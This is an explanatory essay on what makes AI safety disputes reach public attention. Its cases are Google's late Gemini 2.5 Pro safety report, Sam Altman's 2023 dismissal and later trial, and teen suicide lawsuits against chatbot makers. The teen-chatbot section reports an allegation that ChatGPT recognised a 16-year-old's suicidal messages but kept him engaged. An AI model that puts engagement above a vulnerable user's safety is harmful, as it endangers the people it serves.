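# What makes AI safety disputes break through to mainstream public attention

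## How an issue reaches the public, and why most AI safety disputes do not

AI safety disputes have drawn very different amounts of public attention, even when they were similar and involved the same company. Newspapers in many countries reported that Google had dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020, but few people outside the industry heard that Google had released its leading AI model in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised governments.

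An AI safety dispute is a public disagreement about whether the people who build, sell or regulate AI systems are taking enough care to prevent harm. The parties may be companies, employees, researchers, campaigners or governments. The harm may be happening already, as when a hiring program marks down women, or may be a future risk, such as a system that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The term covers disputes over testing, disclosure, military use and the treatment of staff who raise concerns, but generally not those over copyright or market share.

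Most AI safety disputes stay among specialists. A dispute breaks through when general news outlets cover it, not just the technology and trade press, when much of the public knows about it, and when politicians who do not specialise in technology respond to it. Each of these can happen without the others. A magazine may run a long article that few people read, and legislators may sign a letter that hardly any newspapers mention. All three reflect salience, which is how much attention and importance people give an issue. Salience is separate from opinion, since two people can disagree completely about nuclear power and both think it the most pressing question of the year.

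### Media, public and policy agendas

Communication researchers use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some issues, and not others, come to the attention of the media, the public or officials. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) reported the first empirical test. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a candidate, because they expected undecided voters to be most open to influence. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the campaign news in five newspapers, two news magazines and two evening television bulletins that served the town. They then compared how much emphasis the outlets and the voters gave to foreign policy, law and order,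 fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. For prominent news items, the correlation was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from five issues in one town over a few weeks. McCombs and Shaw ruled out one rival explanation, that voters absorb whatever their preferred candidate talks about. Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about that candidate in 18 of 24 comparisons. A harder objection is that journalists and voters may both be reacting to the same real events. In 1973 Ray Funkhouser compared news magazines' coverage of the 1960s with Gallup polls and official statistics, and found that coverage and public concern moved together while neither followed the statistics closely. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues tested the effect of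 coverage by editing television bulletins so that some viewers saw more stories on, say, defence. After several days those viewers rated defence as more important. The claim that coverage influences public priorities therefore has decent support, at least for viewers over a short period.

*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field has since widened from asking which issues become salient to also asking which features of an issue do. This brings it close to the study of frames, which are interpretations of what an issue is about and who is to blame.

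It helps to distinguish three agendas. The media agenda is the set of issues that journalists cover, weighted by prominence, and it emerges unplanned from the daily choices of many editors and reporters. The public agenda is what ordinary people consider important, which pollsters usually measure by asking them to name the country's most important problem. The policy agenda is what officials and legislators spend time on, which researchers trace through hearings, bills and government papers.

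An issue can be prominent on one agenda and almost absent from another. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 AI documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020, about 2,300 pages, and recorded the events officials cited to explain why AI needed attention. Nearly 96 per cent of those events were of kinds such as technical advances, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry and matches between people and game-playing programs. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although journalists reported on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars during those years. Ethics was a theme in 57 of the documents, but officials hardly ever tied it to an incident.

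Schiff worked alone, so no second coder checked his judgments, and his sample is mostly papers from the executive branch. He acknowledges that news about scandals may have influenced legislators or voters in ways those papers would not show. He also used "focusing event" more loosely than most scholars, who reserve it for a sudden, visible and harmful event that makes the public and officials notice a problem at the same time. Even so, his counts make it hard to believe that coverage of AI harms directly shaped federal policy.

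### Limited room

In their influential 1988 paper, *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that few issues get through because public attention is limited, and that the attention a problem draws is not proportional to the harm it does. At any time a society contains far more harmful conditions than people could discuss, so those who care about each one compete for space in "public arenas" such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts, films, campaign groups and foundations. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", since a newspaper has only so many columns and a committee only so many days for hearings. Individuals also have only so much concern left for strangers' problems after work, family and money worries.

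In this model, problems have an advantage if they can be presented as dramatic and new, and if they fit the culture's preoccupations and the interests of powerful groups. Issues lose their appeal with repetition. People who work in one arena also watch the others, so a problem that does well in the press soon appears in hearings and television dramas, and attention concentrates on a few subjects.

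AI gets plenty of news coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected links to 1,218,058 English-language online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that matched a list of AI keywords. A safety dispute therefore competes first with other AI news, such as product launches, investment, job losses and fake videos.

The economist Anthony Downs looked at the same scarcity over time. His "issue-attention cycle", which he set out in 1972 with environmental pollution as the main example, has five stages:

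1. In the pre-problem stage the bad condition exists, and experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often after some dramatic event, the public suddenly notices the problem and believes that society can solve it fairly quickly.
3. People then realise what significant progress would cost, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from things as they are.
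4. Intense interest gradually declines, as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a different issue reaches its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a long limbo with occasional returns of interest, though the agencies and programmes that officials set up in the second stage usually carry on.

Downs thought this pattern most likely when only a minority suffers from the problem, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many people, and when the problem is not intrinsically exciting. Most AI safety disputes meet all three conditions and never leave the first stage. The cycle fits AI in general less neatly. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. Coverage came in at least two waves. It rose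 from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and fell, and a much bigger wave came in 2023, after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. A campaigner who failed to interest anybody in 2021 might have done better with the same material in 2023.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

The 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model is an example of one that stayed in the first stage. It was about a model card, also called a system card, the document in which a developer describes what a model can do, how it tested the model for dangers, and what the tests found.

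Google had made three sets of promises to publish such information, none of them legally binding. It made the first at the White House in July 2023. In October 2023 it committed to a voluntary code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of large economies, and in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks of their models.

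On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying that the model led common benchmarks by wide margins. Transformer, a newsletter read by people who work on AI policy, published *Google breaks its promises*, which called the release one of the most irresponsible of recent times and pointed out that Google's announcement never used the word "safety". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would come with the production version. By then Google had opened the model to all its free users.

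Six days later, in the business magazine *Fortune*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the release with each of the three pledges in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. They also asked Google whether the British or American government's testing institute had examined the model, but Google did not answer that question. Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who found it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google published a fuller, 17-page version. Google's testers had found significant improvement in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level, and the company now mentioned outside testers without naming them.

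The complaint then passed from journalists to campaigners. PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, compiled a dated list of the lapses. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* is fairly careful. It accuses Google of breaking the spirit of the Seoul pledge to test before release, but the letter of only the pledge to explain how governments were involved. On 30 June the group held a mock trial outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, and a local newspaper, the *Islington Tribune*, sent a reporter. The protesters' warning that AI could wipe everybody out was much more newsworthy than a late document, and Loubser opened *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* with it.

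A written question in Parliament on 24 June also asked whether the government would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that the junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that she welcomed a recent Google publication. A second question, on 2 July, asked for an assessment of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's reply, on the same site, was almost identical.

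The campaign's high point came on 29 August, when the British branch published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) carries 63 signatures, though the press reported 60. The signatories belonged to more than ten parties and sat in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among them were a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and the Bishop of Oxford. They asked Google for three things:

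- a definition of "deployment" under which a model counts as deployed once the public can use it
- a timetable for publishing safety evaluations of all future models
- for each release, the names of the government bodies and other outsiders who tested it, and when they did so.

PauseAI UK gave the letter to TIME as an exclusive. Google told the magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had checked Gemini 2.5. It then conceded that the institute had received the model only after its public release. This was probably the most damaging fact in the affair, at least for a British audience, and it came out five months late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the letter in *Fortune* the same day. Three days later, MLex's *Google DeepMind accused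 of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) brought it to subscribers of a regulatory news service.

The complaint did better than most on the three markers of a breakthrough. A general news magazine covered it, although only once and by arrangement. Politicians with no background in technology signed it, but PauseAI UK says on the letter's own page that its volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The names are therefore evidence of diligent campaigning, but weak evidence of what voters were raising with their MPs. The evidence is weakest for wide public awareness. One signatory, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), it took place in Westminster Hall, the secondary chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot vote on it.

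### What kept it out of the news

Whether an issue reaches the public depends partly on how journalists choose stories. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge studied how four newspapers in Norway covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. For example, it helps if the event unfolds on a timescale that suits a daily paper, is large enough to be noticed, has a clear meaning, is unexpected, involves elite nations or people, can be attributed to the actions of individuals, or is bad. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill have revised the list twice for the British media. Their 2017 version has fifteen values, including conflict, drama, surprise, magnitude, relevance to the audience, celebrity, the power elite, good pictures and "shareability", the likelihood that people will pass a story on.

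The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute scores badly on almost all of these criteria. Google's failure was an omission, so the story had no date and no picture. Over five weeks Google went from no model card to a thin one to a longer one, which left less and less to report. The meaning of the omission was also open to argument. Google called the release "experimental", while its critics said that anything the whole public can use is a deployment. The Seoul pledge let companies hold back information whose release would increase risk or give away commercial secrets, and its wording on outside testers set no deadline. The omission was not surprising either. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, Meta had issued a thin card for Llama 4, and by August Elon Musk's xAI had published nothing for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME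 that his group had singled out Google because it was nearby.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out on the same day that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and people filled social media with the results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's launch drew attention away from Google's model altogether, including from the problems with its release.

A second filter is journalists' habit of following official disagreement. The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that American journalists "index" the range of opinion in the news to the range of opinion among officials with power over the decision. He tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of the fight over US aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Critical views were common while Congress was resisting the president and became rarer once Congress gave way, although polls showed that most of the public still opposed the aid.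 Reporters follow officials because quoting them is safe, quick and easy to defend to an editor.

In the Gemini case there was hardly any official disagreement to follow. Clark's two answers were polite. TIME also mentioned reports that ministers had delayed their plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration, which would have given the government a reason to avoid a quarrel. The letter's broad support may even have worked against it. Signatories from more than ten parties made the complaint respectable, but left political correspondents with no contest between parties to write about.

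Public attention also depends on whether people experience an issue themselves. In 1978 Harold Zucker distinguished issues that people meet in their own lives, such as rising prices, from issues they know only through the media, such as the energy crisis at the time. News coverage moved public concern much more on the second kind. Journalists therefore have great influence over AI safety disputes that people cannot observe for themselves, but if they ignore a dispute, nothing in daily life will bring it to public notice. People who used Gemini in April 2025, for example, could not have told from the product that a safety report was missing. Two critics evidently felt this difficulty, because both compared AI to more familiar products. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *Fortune* that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety afterwards, and the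 Bishop of Oxford asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker inviting the public to give feedback when the brakes failed.

The remaining filter is that some groups benefit when the public isn't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers of companies. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper argued that takeover law is complicated and most voters do not care about it, so politicians have little to gain from mastering it and defer to managers and their lobbyists, who know it well. He called this quiet politics. When an issue attracts public attention, politicians have a reason to learn about it and expertise counts for less. Culpepper expected business control to be strongest where public attention is low and the rules are informal,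 because companies then largely write and police the rules themselves. Voluntary AI safety commitments fit that description closely.

Critics can still get something under quiet politics. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The campaign's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, points out the timing, but that alone does not show that the letter was the cause. Google had already supplied the institute with earlier generations of Gemini, as Nolan and Kahn had reported in April, so it may simply have returned to its former practice.

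The size of the harm is a poor guide to which AI disputes people hear about. The Gemini lapse may have drawn little attention because it was minor. Google published a document three weeks late, nobody was harmed, and the tests it reported put the model below the danger level. We cannot rule out this explanation from the Gemini case alone. But Google's parting with Timnit Gebru did not harm the public either, and it made headlines in many countries.

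### Which AI risks journalists report

One dispute that stayed obscure might be a fluke, but content analyses, in which researchers code large numbers of articles by fixed rules, show what journalists covering AI usually focus on.

The broadest study is the one by Allaham and colleagues that counted 1.2 million links. The researchers kept national news outlets, dropped sites with poor factual reputations, and managed to download about a quarter of the remaining articles, since many of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find articles that reported negative effects of AI, which left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The model also sorted the effects by type, and an article could count under more than one.

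| Type of risk | Share of articles | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | lost jobs, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance, effects on mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | child abuse images, sexual fakes, weapons instructions |
| Existential | 7.2% | loss of control, human extinction |
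| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use |

The order fits news values and experience, since readers can picture losing a job or finding a fake video of themselves. But the shares need careful interpretation, because GPT-4o's labels scored only 0.60 for agreement with human coders, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore reported only the six of twelve risk types that the model could identify most reliably. They left out governance risks and failures of AI systems themselves, where a missing safety report would most naturally belong, so the table shows how often journalists wrote about extinction but not how often they wrote about companies that fail to publish safety reports.

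A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a model to code 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa against a standard list of seven risk areas. The model's agreement with human coders reached 0.90. In the United States, the two most common areas were socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 37.3 per cent of articles, and malicious use, at 31.1 per cent. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" reached 20.0 per cent there and 21.4 per cent in Israel, its highest shares in the six countries.

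Within that fifth of coverage, left-leaning American outlets tended to report that chatbots are unreliable and their safeguards easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about loss of control and mass death. They differed just as much on other topics. Right-leaning outlets gave 43.1 per cent of their articles to malicious use, which for them often meant government or companies using AI to push left-wing views, and only 25.7 per cent to socioeconomic and environmental harm. A campaigner's complaint about testing procedures does not clearly fit either side's coverage.

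Coverage of AI also varies with who is quoted. Vicsek and colleagues closely read all 208 articles with AI as their central topic that the three American dailies published from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. People working for companies appeared in 155 of them, politicians or officials in 35, former employees in 32 and activists in 8. When every source had a stake in the product discussed, 71 per cent of articles stressed the benefits of AI, compared with 12 per cent when no source had a stake or the article cited no sources. Articles that quoted former employees were noticeably more critical than those that quoted current staff. The causation may run in either direction, since a reporter planning a critical piece will look for critics. Only a few articles raised the possibility that AI might threaten humanity.

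These counts suggest that Bennett's account needs amending for AI coverage, where the views of company staff have often set the range of debate, well ahead of those of officials. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites similar evidence from Britain. In a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, nearly 60 per cent of UK articles on AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 published studies that mostly found positive evaluations and an economic angle. If product announcements usually prompt the articles, a company that announces a model without mentioning its safety gives reporters a story about the model rather than its safety.

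Nielsen also reports the contrary view of the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that the press has been too eager to print warnings of extinction and has given too little attention to present harms such as discrimination. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in about 7 per cent of articles on AI's harms, which makes it hard to believe that such warnings dominate coverage overall, though they may well dominate the stories people remember.

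Most of the British studies Nielsen draws on, like the American sample of 208 articles, predate ChatGPT, and the tone has probably changed since. João Magalhães and Rik Smit followed *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists at all three papers presented AI as inevitable but its course as undecided. The journalists covered it as a power struggle among governments, corporations, experts and citizens, often with comparisons to nuclear weapons or the climate. Reporters who cover AI this way look for characters and conflict.

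## Personalization: disputes told through people

Personalization means telling a dispute through the acts and motives of named individuals, which makes a story much easier to write. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint, outsiders never learned who at Google had decided to skip the safety report, or why, so reporters could only write about the company.

When a reporter can name the person who made a decision, the story has a protagonist, and the obvious question is why they made it. Colleagues and rivals usually have theories about the motive, and these raise moral questions, such as whether the person lied or put money first. Most readers feel able to answer such questions, although few could say whether a company had tested its model properly. The person's fate is usually unsettled, since they may sue or get their job back, so there is a reason to publish again the next day. Reporters can cover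 all of this without knowing how AI models are tested, so business desks and breakfast television can run the story too.

The clearest example is the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Three days later, *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear* (Zahn, 2023) introduced Altman's temporary replacement to the audience of the American breakfast show *Good Morning America*.

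### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge of the whole organisation. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. On paper, they could overrule the investors, the staff and the chief executive if they thought the mission required it.

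On Friday 17 November 2023 the board used that power. OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that Altman was leaving because the board had found that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no example. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, lost the chair of the board and resigned from the company the same day. That left four directors: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

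The directors had not told anyone what Altman had been dishonest about, so journalists looked for the answer, and most of what they found concerned safety. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. But Emmett Shear, whom the board had brought in as interim chief executive, wrote on X that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). Then Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the directors before the firing about a discovery that might threaten humanity. This was the most dramatic explanation and the one that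 later evidence has supported least.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff wrote to the directors demanding that they resign and reinstate Altman, and threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, if the board refused. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. One of them was Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

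The employees alleged in their letter that OpenAI's executives had urged the directors to step down for the sake of stability (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The directors, they wrote, had answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The staff meant this as proof that the directors were unfit. But OpenAI's structure allowed for that possibility, because directors who answer to humanity rather than to shareholders might have to close a company they had come to think dangerous. The governance question underlying the story about Altman's character was whether four people should hold that power and who should check them.

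OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board. People who followed the story to the end learned that a nonprofit board could dismiss the head of the best-known AI company but could not keep him out once nearly all the staff objected.

General news outlets all over the world covered those five days, but the other signs of a breakthrough are weaker. Politicians said little. On the day Altman returned, a Washington panel discussed the affair, and Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) reports that the speakers could not tell which side legislators would take. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw only "a little bit of a policy angle". Public knowledge of Altman was also patchy. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy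 businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that at a 2026 trial in Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI's offices, Elon Musk was well known to the jury pool, but fewer people knew who Altman was, even if they were familiar with ChatGPT.

### What came out later

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the November statement had described their reasons accurately and that they had the right to dismiss him. But it also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had acted hastily,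 without giving him a chance to respond. WilmerHale's client was the board that had replaced these directors, so its judgment of Altman calls for some caution.

According to Fortune (2024), Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that a paper she had co-written the previous October had infuriated Altman because it described the safety approach of a rival company, Anthropic, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

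Most of the detail about Altman's dismissal came out in court. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, put $38 million into it and later started a competitor. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit mission. The trial opened in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. She attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of a secret discovery. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and RTÉ reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for it. He said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

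Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reported her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models for safety before release. McCauley spoke of growing doubts that the nonprofit board was overseeing the commercial arm, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Altman rejected the general accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings.

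These four former insiders were hardly neutral witnesses. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies. But all four described the same fault under oath. Their evidence also suggests it was a mistake to ask whether the dispute was about safety or honesty, because a board depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. Directors who cannot believe him about safety reviews cannot supervise safety, whatever they think of any particular product. Shear's denial and Toner's account can therefore both be true.

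Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury, which had only an advisory role, took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims without ruling on the governance question.

### Teenagers and chatbots

In a second group of cases, the people at the centre are victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families followed. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the April death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian.

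The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious Adam's messages were but let the conversation continue because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether "OpenAI and Sam Altman rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market", which made Altman a character in the story too. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

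Companies and officials reacted quickly to the Raine case. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the parents sued, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. Sixteen days later, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. Five days after that, Matthew Raine and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee.

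But by the time the Raines came forward, Garcia had been campaigning for most of a year, and journalists had revealed in mid-August that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Federal officials took at least as long to act after Garcia's lawsuit as they had after Altman's dismissal.

| Response | After Altman's dismissal (November 2023) | After Garcia's lawsuit (October 2024) |
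|---|---|---|
| Federal inquiry | about 3 months: the Securities and Exchange Commission, on whether OpenAI had misled investors | about 11 months: the Federal Trade Commission, on chatbots and children |
| Senate hearing with a participant as witness | 10 months: Toner | 11 months: Garcia and Matthew Raine |
| State law | none on who controls an AI company | about 7 months: New York; about 12 months: California |

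The main difference is in the last row. New York's law, which legislators passed as part of the state budget in May 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law in October that also adds protections for children and lets injured users sue. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from minors. The question of who controls OpenAI went instead to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who used their existing powers over charities. In October 2025 they let the company restructure its commercial arm on conditions that included the nonprofit keeping control.

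Several things probably explain why the chatbot cases produced statutes and the OpenAI story did not. Readers of the OpenAI story could not easily tell who had been harmed, and the staff, who were closest to the events, had sided with the man the board accused. The chatbot cases involved a dead child, a grieving parent, and an obvious remedy, which was to make the chatbot respond properly to a user in danger. State legislators had also spent several years writing laws about children and social media, so they had the habit and the drafting experience. Parents can also watch their own children use a chatbot, which probably makes the issue more familiar to them than a boardroom dispute.

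The two laws follow the victims' stories and deal with children and conversations about self-harm. Neither covers testing before release, the subject of the lawyer's larger accusation that OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT before it was ready.

### Do people care more about one victim than about many?

Campaigners who build a case around one person often rely on the identified victim effect, the claim that people will do more for a particular person than for a larger number of anonymous ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported the best-known evidence in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants read figures about hunger in Africa, such as the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food aid. Others saw a photograph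 and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. On average, those shown Rokia gave $2.83 and those shown the figures gave $1.17.

Half of each group first read a short explanation of this tendency. Those participants gave Rokia $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. Learning about the bias made people less generous to the one child and no more generous to the millions. In another experiment, with 159 people, the average donations were $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the figures alone and $1.43 for Rokia together with the figures. Taken at face value, this means that campaigners weaken a human story when they add the wider statistics.

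There is good reason not to take the Rokia finding at face value. The groups were small, about 30 people each in the first experiment. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled 41 studies, found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was most reliable for a single photographed child living in poverty, as in Rokia's case.

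Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies in 2023, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results over null ones. Their estimate of the effect was 0.002, practically zero. They also repeated Small and colleagues' study and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and records it as a failure. A close repeat of Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's related experiment, with 1,835 Americans, also found no effect, though these participants were deciding about imaginary money.

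Two other sets of experiments relate more closely to public attention. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that identified victims produced stronger emotions but did not make people more willing to donate. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many on measures of donations, volunteering or policy support.

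The psychology therefore supports the modest claim that a named victim can make people feel more, but not that they will then give more or back a new law. None of these experiments measured attention, since every participant was shown the appeal. Outside the laboratory, an editor has to choose the story and a reader has to open it. The better evidence for personalization is about newsrooms, where stories about people score well on the news values that journalists apply and are cheaper to report. Legislators also know that inviting a bereaved parent to testify will attract television cameras.

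### The cost, and the reply

The standard criticism of personalized news comes from Lance Bennett, the political scientist who showed how closely reporters follow disagreement among officials. In *News: The Politics of Illusion* (first published in 1983), he listed personalization among the main biases of American journalism. He argued that reporters focus on the people in a story and neglect the institutions behind it, so audiences react to the people without seeing what caused the problem or what might solve it.

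Shanto Iyengar found some experimental support for this in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Viewers shown television reports about particular poor people were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their poverty than viewers shown reports about poverty in general, who were more likely to blame society or government. The effect varied by subject and hardly appeared for unemployment.

The Altman story fits Bennett's description. Musk asked the court to remove Altman, though a different chief executive would not settle how a nonprofit should control an AI company. WilmerHale also had to judge whether Altman deserved to be removed. OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board and, further down the same post, changes to its rules, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the trial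 as a contest between two accounts of who had betrayed OpenAI's mission, with Musk's lawyers attacking Altman's credibility. One of the most widely shared exhibits, and the subject of many jokes, was a text exchange from the weekend of the dismissal. Altman had asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." After the verdict, Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the trial had exposed a wider gap between those who build AI and those who must live with it.

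Personalization can also endanger the people who represent an industry in the news, because hostility to the industry can be directed at them. In April 2026, attackers struck Altman's San Francisco home twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to the authorities, hatred of AI motivated the first attack, and prosecutors allege that the 20-year-old suspect intended to kill Altman. Nobody has shown that news coverage prompted that attack.

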